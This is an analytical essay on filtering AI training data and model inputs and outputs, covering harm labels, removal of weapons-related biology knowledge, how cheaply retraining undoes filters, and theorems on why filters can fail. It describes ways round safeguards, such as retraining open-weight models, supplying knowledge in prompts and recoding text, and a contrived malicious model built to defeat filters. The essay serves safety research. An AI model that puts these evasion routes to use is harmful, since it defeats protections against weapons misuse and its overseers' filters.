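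The question "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" expresses a harmful intention but contains no instructions. Llama 3.1 labeled it unsafe on both intention and instructions. On texts that were unsafe by one of these criteria and safe by the other, GPT-5.2 got both labels right between 17% and 53% of the time, depending on the dataset, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 7% and 47%. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

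Part of this failure may come from the reference labels. Zhang and colleagues set these labels by applying cut-offs to scores from GPT-4.1, an older model, but did not give the cut-offs to the tested models. Five human annotators checked 200 of the texts, and their majority verdict matched the labels 82% of the time for wording, 84% for intention and 98% for instructions. This agreement is high enough to support the general finding, but the tested models' exact percentages are less reliable, and newer models may do better.

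The annotators agreed more often about instructions (83%) than about intention (71%). A filter for weapons-related knowledge has an easier task in this respect because it can ignore the author's attitude.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) had more success with *CoPE* in making a model follow a stated criterion. They gave their 9-billion-parameter model a written policy with every text, and trained it on identical texts that violated one policy but were acceptable under another. The model could not succeed by learning a general sense of what looks harmful, so it had to use the policy. Its F1 score for hate speech was 0.91, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o.

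They achieved this partly by avoiding policies that required the hardest judgements, those about an author's intentions or the truth of a claim. They also revised each policy until a labelling system gave nearly the same answers under two wordings of it. Even so, F1 was only 0.73 for harassment. The researchers don't know whether inconsistent data or the difficulty of the subject caused this. The score may be low because harassment often depends on the history between two people, which a single message may not reveal.

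A model trained on one fixed set of harm categories may adapt badly to another. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 4, when given the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, did worse than the general-purpose model Meta built it from. A safety model designed to accept different policies caught most violations but also flagged too many acceptable posts.

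### When "unsafe" means something else

Advertisers use a very different criterion from safety teams. They pay "brand safety" companies to keep their advertisements away from unpleasant subjects, however responsibly a journalist has covered them. An airline doesn't want its advertisement beside a report of a plane crash, even though a safety team would class that report as topical and a good safety filter should keep it.

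Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, collected the ratings that three large brand safety companies gave to 4,352 articles on 51 news sites. They found that 44% of the rated articles had been called unsafe by at least one company. A developer who used such ratings to clean training data would lose a large part of professional journalism, although hardly any of it is hateful.

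The companies were inconsistent despite their narrower purpose. They disagreed on 42% of the articles that all three had rated. When at least one company flagged an article for hate speech, they disagreed about that label 87% of the time, compared with 57% for death or injury. It is usually plain from the text whether an article mentions a death, but whether it counts as hate speech depends much more on the definition. The companies also use different categories and risk levels, so some of the disagreement is about what advertisers want rather than what the article contains.

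Even one organisation can change its criterion. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) used 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, which the platform's moderators had rated for stirring up hostility between men and women. A revised policy with new exemptions changed the correct label for 10,000 of the posts, though their text and images stayed the same. The average precision of a classifier trained for the task fell from 77% to 65%, and its recall fell from 77% to 66%.

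Lu and colleagues built a system that compares each new post with similar past cases and gives it the label most of them have. When the policy changes, moderators edit the labels of the stored cases. After such a change, the system's precision fell only from 85% to 83% and its recall from 84% to 83%. The comparison with a classifier that wasn't retrained probably overstates the system's advantage, because retraining on the new labels would presumably have restored much of the classifier's accuracy. A developer who stores labels with the training pages could revise them in the same way before each training run. But pages that an earlier filter deleted can't be relabelled unless the developer kept a copy or collects them again.

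## Removing dangerous technical knowledge

A laboratory method works equally well whether it comes from a vaccine paper or an extremist's manual, so a filter for dangerous technical knowledge can ignore the writer's attitude. The harm depends on who uses the method and for what purpose, and a filter can't determine either from the document. Developers therefore delete documents by topic, knowing that this also makes the model less useful to legitimate researchers.

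Dangerous technical knowledge is the strongest case for a fixed filter. Under Elkan's decision rule, a developer who considers a missed harm a hundred times as bad as a wrongful deletion should delete every document with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. That ratio may well be too low for knowledge that could help someone kill thousands of people. Most users never ask about such methods, so they lose little when the documents are removed.

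The case for removing dangerous knowledge from training data is even stronger for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that worked on *Deep Ignorance*, argues that refusal training and filters on users' prompts are plausibly effective only when people use a model through an interface its developer monitors. Someone who has downloaded a model can remove those safeguards but cannot extract knowledge the model never acquired. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

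### Models that never learned the subject

For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues built a two-stage filter. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on biology relevant to weapons, then searched all the training data for those terms. They kept documents containing fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, without further review. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then checked the rest and deleted those it scored as hazardous. Because the classifier processed only about 8% of the documents, running it took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

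The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Their strictest filter deleted every document the word list caught, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a final phase that used more specialised text. Even the weaker version used the classifier only in the final phase. So the best-known result in favour of filtering comes largely from a word list, the same kind of tool that did so badly on C4.

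A word list probably works better here because technical terms have fewer innocent meanings than "sex" or "dick", and because this list required two matches. The researchers also chose to delete too much rather than too little. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the project's hazardous-biology classifier had a precision of 44% at a recall of 98%. They connect these figures with the deletion of over 8% of the data, but the word list caused that deletion, so it is unclear which stage the figures describe. If 44% of the deleted web documents had been hazardous, such documents would have made up 3.7% of the corpus. That is implausibly high for general web text, so the filter's precision on the web was presumably much lower.

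The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they also made two harder versions. The first leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the second, they measured the probability the model gave each answer without showing it the other options. The filtered models scored at about chance on this second version.

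On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one, as intended. But circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of dangerous text, lowered scores further.

Filtering caused no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. It also seemed to preserve knowledge of ordinary biology, but the researchers tested this only with high school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap too much with the hazardous material. That makes sense for checking basic biology, but it means the test could not detect the loss to virologists, the kind of legitimate user who would lose most from the filter.

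### Putting the knowledge back

Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can try to teach it the subject that was filtered out. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of weapons-related biology. Existing methods of suppressing knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking, one of these methods, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the hazardous material.

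This is a large improvement, but the protection is still small in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that the computing needed to reverse the safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training text, and point out that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. That figure includes writing the test questions, so it overstates the cost of the text alone.

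The reason the filtered models are harder to retrain is also disputed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that missing information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning, and that the filtered models' measured advantage could disappear without any change in the information they contain.

A developer may be able to make a subject harder for a model to relearn by training the model against it as well as filtering it out of the data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that trained the model to be worse at predicting medical text. An attacker would need over 20 times as much medical text to make their one-billion-parameter model match an unfiltered model on medical papers as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the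 model somewhat worse at predicting other text, although this trade-off improved as models grew.

Teaching a model false information worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately incorrect biology to the final phase of training, but found no compelling evidence that this improved on filtering. The false documents often raised scores on the hazardous-biology test, perhaps because they still made the model more familiar with how biologists write.

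### Answers supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another model write a question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

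This weakness matters less if the attacker already has the right paper, because a model that repeats its contents may add little. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about models with search tools, arguing that if a model can find the information by searching, so can its user. This argument is weaker for a capable model that finds, compares and explains dozens of papers that a novice could not follow. The test in *Deep Ignorance* required reading only one abstract, so it does not measure that kind of help.

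The same ability can be useful when the developer controls access. The developer could train its model without the dangerous material and let only approved researchers connect it to a database of that material. It would then not have to decide before training who may use the knowledge.

### Why knowledge may be easier to remove than behaviour

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that removing toxic text can make a model harder to train to behave well. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because harmful behaviour requires less precise knowledge than science does. A model can be rude, or try to comply with a harmful request, without knowing any particular fact. But it usually has to learn a scientific fact from a small number of documents, so deleting those documents can be enough to keep the model from learning it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)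 likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

This hypothesis is plausible, but it would not apply equally to every technical subject. A programmer who learns to find security flaws can fix or exploit them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) therefore treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging cyber defence. In biology, at least some of the dangerous material is confined to specialised papers.

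O'Brien and colleagues also don't solve the problem of defining harm. They acknowledge that dual-use abilities and the way harm depends on context create grey areas that people can exploit, but they use the existing test as their target. Their success shows that a filter can remove a chosen subject, but not whether that subject was the right one to remove.

### Anthropic's experiment and its "33%"

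In August 2025, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a similar experiment by Chen, Tucker and colleagues covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a 33% reduction.

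That percentage refers to the models' margin above guessing. Guessing among four answers gives 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8 points above it:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering therefore removed about a third of the margin. If the models guessed at random whenever they had not learned the answer, the unfiltered model would have learned about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%.

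Subtracting the chance level is reasonable, because no filter can make a model do worse than guessing except by luck. But "33%" is easy to misread as a one-third drop in accuracy, which fell by 2.9 percentage points. Each accuracy also has a margin of ±0.4 points, and if these are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. The unfiltered model knew so little that the experiment is weak evidence about models that know a lot.

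Filtering caused no significant drop in general knowledge, science, code or prose. The mathematics results were noisier, with some thresholds lowering scores and others raising them.

Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers, from a list of dangerous names to a large language model given written rules. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's stronger models. The harmless documents were its answers to ordinary science questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version without refusal training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules distinguished them best, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

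Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so it was used as a second step after the small model. This combination did not reduce dangerous knowledge, and models trained on its output scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The small model worked better alone, and adding the list of names did not consistently help.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Real web pages may differ too much from the synthetic documents used to choose the classifier. Harm may also be too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt, while a fine-tuned model can learn the distinction from examples. A simpler explanation may be that the second step reviewed only documents the first had flagged. In that case, it could restore some of those documents but not remove any others, so the combined filter would have deleted less than the first step alone.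 The slight increase in dangerous knowledge may also just be noise.

Whichever explanation is right, an F1 score of 0.96 on invented documents was a poor guide to how well the filter would work. The invented documents were answers to either science or weapons questions, whereas a real page may be a news story, a safety manual or a student's notes. The researchers read samples of the pages their chosen classifier flagged and found that these pages matched the intended subject. That check can detect wrongful deletions but not harmful pages the classifier missed.

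The researchers also used WMDP questions both to choose the classifier and to test the models, so the experiment provides little evidence about dangerous knowledge that WMDP does not cover.

### Deleting words instead of documents

A biology textbook may contain one dangerous paragraph among hundreds of useful pages. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard the whole book or keep the dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford avoided this choice in their medical experiments by filtering individual tokens, with the aim of removing medical knowledge while preserving biology.

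The classifier gives every token a probability of being medical, using the text on both sides of it. It needs that text because "virus" may refer to an infection or a computer program. It also has to recognise whole phrases, so that it flags all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

The researchers then tried two ways of keeping the model from learning the flagged tokens. Loss masking lets the model read these tokens but does not train it to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

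Both methods reduced medical knowledge with less loss of biology knowledge than deleting whole documents. Removing tokens still lowered biology scores slightly but did not affect other sciences or non-scientific subjects. More aggressive thresholds did more damage, including to subjects outside medicine. The filter therefore still removes some wanted knowledge, mostly in the subjects closest to its target.

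The researchers report that token removal caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine for their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could therefore learn to predict medical text equally well with about one 7,000th of the computing power. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, which is encouraging because many safeguards become weaker on larger models.

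The 7,000-fold figure presumably relies on extending the trend for unfiltered models well below the smallest one, because the models in the study covered only about a hundredfold range of computing power. It does not mean that a filtered model is 7,000 times less useful for medical questions, or that retraining it would cost 7,000 times as much. More direct tests also showed a large effect. Models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two medical exams, and after token removal their written answers to health questions were correct at most a tenth as often.

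Token removal also made it harder to retrain the models to recover the lost knowledge. An attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to undo token removal as to undo a leading method of suppressing knowledge after training. Document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text to undo as that method. O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger advantage for document filtering, but the two studies used different subjects, model sizes and comparison methods, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

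The finding that filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better also applies only to token removal. The model trained on data with whole documents deleted refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### Mislabelled text

All these methods depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly changed some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting more text, but this does more damage to the abilities the developer wants to keep.

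Shilov and colleagues found the same weakness when they tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Filtering became sharply less effective when even a small share of the Spanish stories got through. A method like modular pretraining, which confines the flagged knowledge to a small set of parameters that the developer can delete, worked better. Unlabelled Spanish text tended to update the same parameters, so missed text reduced this method's effectiveness less.

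They also tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When they deleted only biology articles, an attacker needed 85 million tokens of biology to restore the knowledge. Deleting medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well raised this only to 92 million. The parameter method also required 92 million while preserving more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects, though it slowed training by about 6%. These were very small models, but the comparison suggests that deleting several neighbouring subjects can remove a lot of other knowledge while adding little protection.

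A better filter might select text by how much it teaches a model rather than by topic. *Bergson* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* mostly on weapons-related biology. They estimated how much each token had contributed to the model's test performance, then trained it again without the most influential 10%. This raised its error on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The result suggests that relatively few tokens account for much of the knowledge, but random deletion is a weak baseline, and a good topic classifier would be a more informative comparison.

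### Viral proteins

The October 2026 protein study tests filtering with hardly any labelling errors. Its models train only on protein sequences, learning to predict missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Public databases record which organism each protein comes from, so the researchers could find viral proteins without judging a writer's purpose or the meaning of a sentence.

Researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. The effect on viral proteins grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved only 36% as much with filtering as without it. For other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

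The effect of filtering varied widely between groups of viruses. In the largest model, one family accounted for more than three-quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences, and for several other families filtering hardly affected predictions about mutations. Broadening the filter to delete 42 times as many sequences increased the effect only about 1.6-fold in a model with 650 million parameters.

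Further training on the deleted sequences restored nearly all the lost ability. The computing cost rose with model size, to at most about $80 for the largest model. Because the deleted sequences are mostly public, an attacker would not face the data-collection costs that O'Brien and colleagues hope will protect language models. The study trained only one model of each kind, and a model that predicts proteins well cannot necessarily be used to cause harm. Still, the study shows that cheap retraining can undo a filter's effect even when the filter makes almost no mistakes.

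The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the research, calls filtering effective and selective but not necessarily durable. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) adds that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify releasing a model's parameters openly. That justification is weak if the people a developer worries about can use the model's code and download the missing data, because they could then undo the filtering for $80.

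### The dispute over Jerry Wei's remarks

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged the main attraction of filtering, which is that jailbreaks and stolen parameters would matter much less if a model knew nothing about a dangerous subject. But deleting only information directly about weapons had relatively little effect on what the models could do. Deleting more had mixed results, and Wei expected that an effective filter would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists.

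Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models use tools to do their own research. Anthropic had also tried to filter such data, but did not think the result gave enough assurance against misuse. Wei preferred classifiers that check prompts and answers while the model is in use, because the company can update them when someone finds a way around them. Wei thought filtering might still suit subjects with few legitimate uses.

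This partly fits the public evidence. Anthropic's earlier filter removed only a third of a small amount of knowledge, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* readily used information in the prompt. But Wei gave no numbers, and the conclusion drawn from the 2025 experiment was much more positive.

A *Deep Ignorance* researcher replied that more evidence was needed before anyone changed their mind in either direction. The researcher asked, among other things, whether Anthropic had filtered with a simple word list or in several stages, how much related knowledge the models had lost, and whether the company had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. The researcher also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, adding general biology text had prevented most of the damage to ordinary biology knowledge.

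If an experiment removes biology text and puts nothing in its place, researchers may attribute damage to the filter that a developer could have avoided. However, the *Deep Ignorance* results come from testing a fairly small model on textbook-style questions, while Wei was concerned with whether a leading model could help someone in practice. A model that fails a multiple-choice test can still be useful when it has a search engine.

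Others in the discussion raised an objection that Wei's statement did not make, that a capable model may work out the missing knowledge from what it still knows. A commenter had made a similar point after O'Brien announced the 2025 results in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, suggesting that a user could describe the effect they wanted without naming the weapon, and the model might reason its way to an answer. People first discovered these techniques without reading about them, so in principle a sufficiently capable model could too. A user might also combine several answers that are harmless by themselves.

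There is little direct evidence on how often this would work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that passed a filter. The protein study gives mixed evidence. Its models depended heavily on having seen sequences from a particular viral family, and did not readily use data from other families to make up for missing sequences. But further training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins closed 63% of the filtered model's original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered one remained behind.

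These were small models that only predict proteins. The largest language model of known size in the experiments described here had 6.9 billion parameters, and none of the experiments asked a leading model to work out a dangerous procedure from general science. This kind of inference seems likely to become a bigger problem as models reason better, but nobody has published a measurement of how quickly.

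Some people also questioned whether filtering would add anything to safeguards that work while a model is in use. A model with a search engine needs those safeguards however well its developer filters the training data. The main argument for using filtering as one layer among several is that the safeguards are imperfect, and an attacker who gets past them still has to supply the knowledge the model lacks.

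Filtering may also make the other safeguards more effective. Rathi and Radford argue that an advanced model without the relevant knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, which would give a monitor more text to examine. This benefit depends on the model writing its reasoning down.

Filtering matters most when other safeguards are missing. Anthropic can monitor how people use its models, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its use on other people's computers. Wei's preference for monitoring is therefore compatible with strict filtering for open-weight models, although the protein study suggests that filtering alone is not enough for them either.

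*Deep Ignorance* also suggests that companies that control access to their models train a copy of the filtered model on the deleted material and offer it only to registered users, such as biologists. An approved user could still misuse the copy, but the company could base approval on who the user is and why they need the knowledge.

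## What computability theory and cryptography prove about filters

Computer scientists have proved that certain kinds of filter can never be perfect, even with full access to the text's context. These theorems are about programs and the prompts and answers of running models. They imply very little about how well a developer can filter training data, though people sometimes cite them as proof that filtering is hopeless.

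### Rice's theorem

No general method can answer certain questions about programs. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program doesn't always give the answer, because a program that is still running after a million steps might stop at the next one.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or loops forever. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) explains the proof for beginners. Suppose that a program called HALTS always gave the right answer. One could then write a second program that runs HALTS on the second program's own description, loops forever if HALTS returns "stops", and stops if HALTS returns "loops". HALTS is wrong about this program either way, so it cannot exist.

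Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this result to nearly every question about what programs do. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. The property must also depend only on behaviour, so two programs that always give the same results either both have it or both lack it. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it squares the number it is given, but a simple text search can check whether its code contains the word "square".

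The proof turns any such checker into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program squares its input. To find out whether some program A halts, we could write a new program that runs A, ignores the result, and then squares its own input. The new program squares its input if and only if A halts, so we could use the checker to find out whether A halts. No program can determine that for every A, so the checker cannot exist. The same argument works for any non-trivial property, though sometimes it has to start from the property's opposite.

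Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, used a similar argument against perfect virus detectors. A program could run the detector on itself, then infect other programs only if the detector found it harmless.

### Text that contains programs

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied Rice's theorem to language models. Models can write code, and a provider may want to block code that would act as malware. Rice's theorem implies that no filter can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted, unless the provider permits every behaviour or none. Programs are text, so no filter can sort all texts correctly either.

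However, Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, because it assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length. A computer with limited memory has a limited number of possible states. If it runs for more steps than it has states, it must have repeated one, and from then on it will loop forever. The halting problem therefore has a solution for real computers, but nobody could use it. Even 16 kilobytes of memory allow 2¹³¹⁰⁷² states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. (Evans gives 81 digits, which is a slip.)

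Limited memory thus makes the problem solvable in principle. Checking every case would take an absurd amount of computation, but the theorem no longer rules out a faster method that works for the programs people actually write. Glukhov and colleagues cite the long struggle against malware to show that the problem is hard in practice, but this evidence comes from experience rather than from the theorem.

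Glukhov and colleagues add two arguments that also cover texts of limited length. First, recoding a text preserves its meaning for anyone who can undo the recoding, so a filter cannot determine whether the text is harmful without information about what the recipient can undo. Second, a user may be able to combine several harmless answers into something harmful. The first argument assumes that the model follows instructions very reliably, and the second assumes that the user already knows how the pieces fit together. They concede that neither assumption always holds.

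### Filters that are weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove limits on filters placed around a model. Its main theorem concerns filters that check prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of adversarial prompts that can make the model produce harmful output and that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones.

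The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which someone can create quickly but nobody else can solve without a set amount of computing time, even with many processors. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), also assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Both are standard assumptions in cryptography. Other versions of the theorem cover filters with far more computing time, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker.

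*Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, states how much weaker than the model the filter has to be. If the model takes time *t* to produce a token, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^ε, for some constant ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and *t* were a trillion steps, the filter would be limited to roughly a million steps. Ball and colleagues argue that real guardrail models fit their assumption, because the largest version of Llama Guard has about 12 billion parameters and leading models have many more. But a guardrail ten or even a hundred times smaller than the model isn't obviously weak enough for the theorem to cover.

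The theorem proves that at least one model defeats the filter. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that it does not show that an arbitrary deployed model is vulnerable, because the proof replaces the honest model with a malicious one. In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues themselves call the malicious model's behaviour "contrived and deliberately pathological".

They defend the result by arguing that an outside body, such as a regulator, may have to filter a model it cannot inspect. A filter guaranteed to work in that situation must work for every possible model, so a single counterexample rules out the guarantee. They also note that cryptographic weaknesses have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, as when an attacker took more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That history is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it is not evidence about any particular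 model.

A second theorem covers filters that check a model's answers. Such a filter can fail even when it uses more computing time than the model. But the theorem proves this only for some model and some measure of harm, and neither the model nor the filter has access to that measure. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore does not show which real harms are hard to recognise.

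### What changes when the text is a corpus

Undecidability is a fact about infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a training corpus is finite. If every text in it has a correct label, a perfect filter exists in the form of a table that lists those labels. Compiling the table may be hopelessly expensive, but Rice's theorem does not forbid it. (The error floor is a different kind of limit, because it applies when one text has different correct labels in different contexts.)

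Most training text isn't code, and even for code, Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on what a program does. A developer wants to know what a model will learn from a program, which also depends on how the program is written. Ransomware that crashes at once because of a bug is harmless to run, but a model could still learn the technique from it. A model may also learn more from a program with clear comments than from an unreadable one that does exactly the same thing.

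What a model learns from a text is also computable in principle, because a developer can train one model with the text and one without it, then compare them. Training twice for every document would be far too expensive, but developers can make this comparison for a whole subject, as *Deep Ignorance* did for weapons-related biology.

Where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a filter that never misses malicious code and never deletes harmless code. A developer can remove all malicious code by deleting all code, but the resulting model will not be able to program. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which relied on its word list alone, reflected a milder version of this tradeoff.

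The main theorem of Ball and colleagues depends on the filter being much faster than the model. A prompt filter has to be fast because a user is waiting, but a training-data filter runs once, before the model exists, so it can be slower. Training a model on a passage takes roughly three times as much computing as running the model on it. A developer could therefore run a filter as large as the new model over the entire corpus with about a third of the computing that training requires. Few would pay for that much computing, but no theorem forces them to use a smaller filter.

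The theorem also requires text whose harmful meaning takes far more computing time to uncover than the filter has. During ordinary pretraining, a model spends about as little computing time on each passage as a filter of the same size would. If the filter could not uncover the meaning in that time, the model probably could not learn it then either. This reasoning does not cover every effect of training, since a separate theorem shows that a model can pick up traits from another model's outputs even when their visible content seems unrelated to those traits.

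The biggest difference is that a training corpus mostly has no adversary. Ball and colleagues assume an attacker who chooses prompts to defeat the filter, and the proofs about programs use a program written to defeat the checker. Most people who write recipes, court reports and forum posts don't know or care how a training-data filter will treat their text. Dog whistles and coded reviews are exceptions, because their writers are probably trying to get past moderators. But those writers also want other people to understand them, so a filter that learns the code has a fair chance of catching their text. Worst-case reasoning becomes more relevant if someone plants text on the web to influence a model.

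Glukhov and colleagues' argument about combining harmless pieces is the easiest to apply to training data. It applies even without a hostile writer, because a model may combine facts from thousands of harmless documents. A filter that judges each document separately would not detect this. However, the argument shows only that this could happen, not how often it does. A developer can also delete a whole subject from the training data, including its harmless pieces, which is much harder for a filter that receives one answer at a time.

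### Worst cases and averages

A worst-case theorem establishes that every filter gets at least one input wrong, but not how many. A virus detector that misjudged one file in a billion would be consistent with the theorem and still be excellent.

An extreme example comes from *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013), which describes a fast algorithm that solves the halting problem for almost all programs on one common type of idealised computer. The share of programs it can handle approaches 100% as the programs get larger. This does not contradict Turing's result, because there are always some programs the algorithm cannot handle.

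The algorithm works because the idealised computer's tape has a left end, and nearly every randomly chosen program soon runs off it. The proof fails if the tape is endless in both directions, which Hamkins and Miasnikov call unsatisfactory. They also point out that almost all possible C++ programs would fail to compile if one included those with syntax errors. Neither fact helps anyone check real software. A filter's average performance is informative only if it is measured on the kind of input the filter will receive, so a developer has to test a training-data filter on web pages.

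Malware detection is a more realistic comparison. People still use antivirus software more than forty years after Cohen's proof. Testers don't expect any product to be perfect, so they compare products by their errors. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) covered 20 products and lowered the awards of those with high false-alarm rates.

In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) measured how much a classifier's average performance can differ from its performance on hard cases. They trained a simple classifier on 2.6 million files collected over a year, half of them malicious, and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. It detected 94.5% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

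A harder test included 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. On a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, a classifier fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test to 0.572 on the harder one. Part of the drop occurred because only 2% of the files in the harder test were malicious, compared with half in the ordinary test, and precision falls when malicious files are rare.

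A third test gives a fairer comparison. It included 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data. These files made up only 0.9% of the test, and the classifier scored 0.899. Malware from new families was therefore much easier to detect than malware that had already evaded other detectors, even though it made up a smaller share of its test.

Filtering training data should be easier than detecting malware in that few writers are trying to evade the filter, but it is harder in that people disagree more about what is harmful. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it in a later scan, and as harmless if none did. (Malware that no product ever detects therefore counts as harmless, which makes the results look better than they are.) A later check does not produce a comparable consensus on whether an insult or a political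 rant is harmful.

Low average error is also more useful when filtering a corpus than when filtering prompts. An attacker may need only one prompt to get through and can keep trying until one does, whereas one missed page among billions usually has little effect on a model. A small share of missed pages can still matter, though, as the experiments with mislabelled text showed. The theorems don't settle whether a filter's error rate is low enough, so developers can only find out by experiment.

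### Claims that go beyond the theorems

Neither the theorem about prompts nor the theorem about answers shows that every system has a hole, although Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that the results should hold for "any filter-based alignment system, and for any future technologies". The first theorem covers only filters much weaker than the model, and Marinov and Fitzgerald note that it does not rule out an equally powerful one. The second covers stronger filters but relies on a specially constructed measure of harm. Quanta's claim is also not about training data, since the article lists training on carefully curated data as an alternative to such filters.

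Ball and colleagues also go too far in concluding that resources for safety "must match or exceed those invested in capability". They prove that prompt filters much weaker than the model cannot provide a guarantee for every model. This does not show that equal resources are necessary or sufficient. Safety spending also pays for things other than filters, including better training data.

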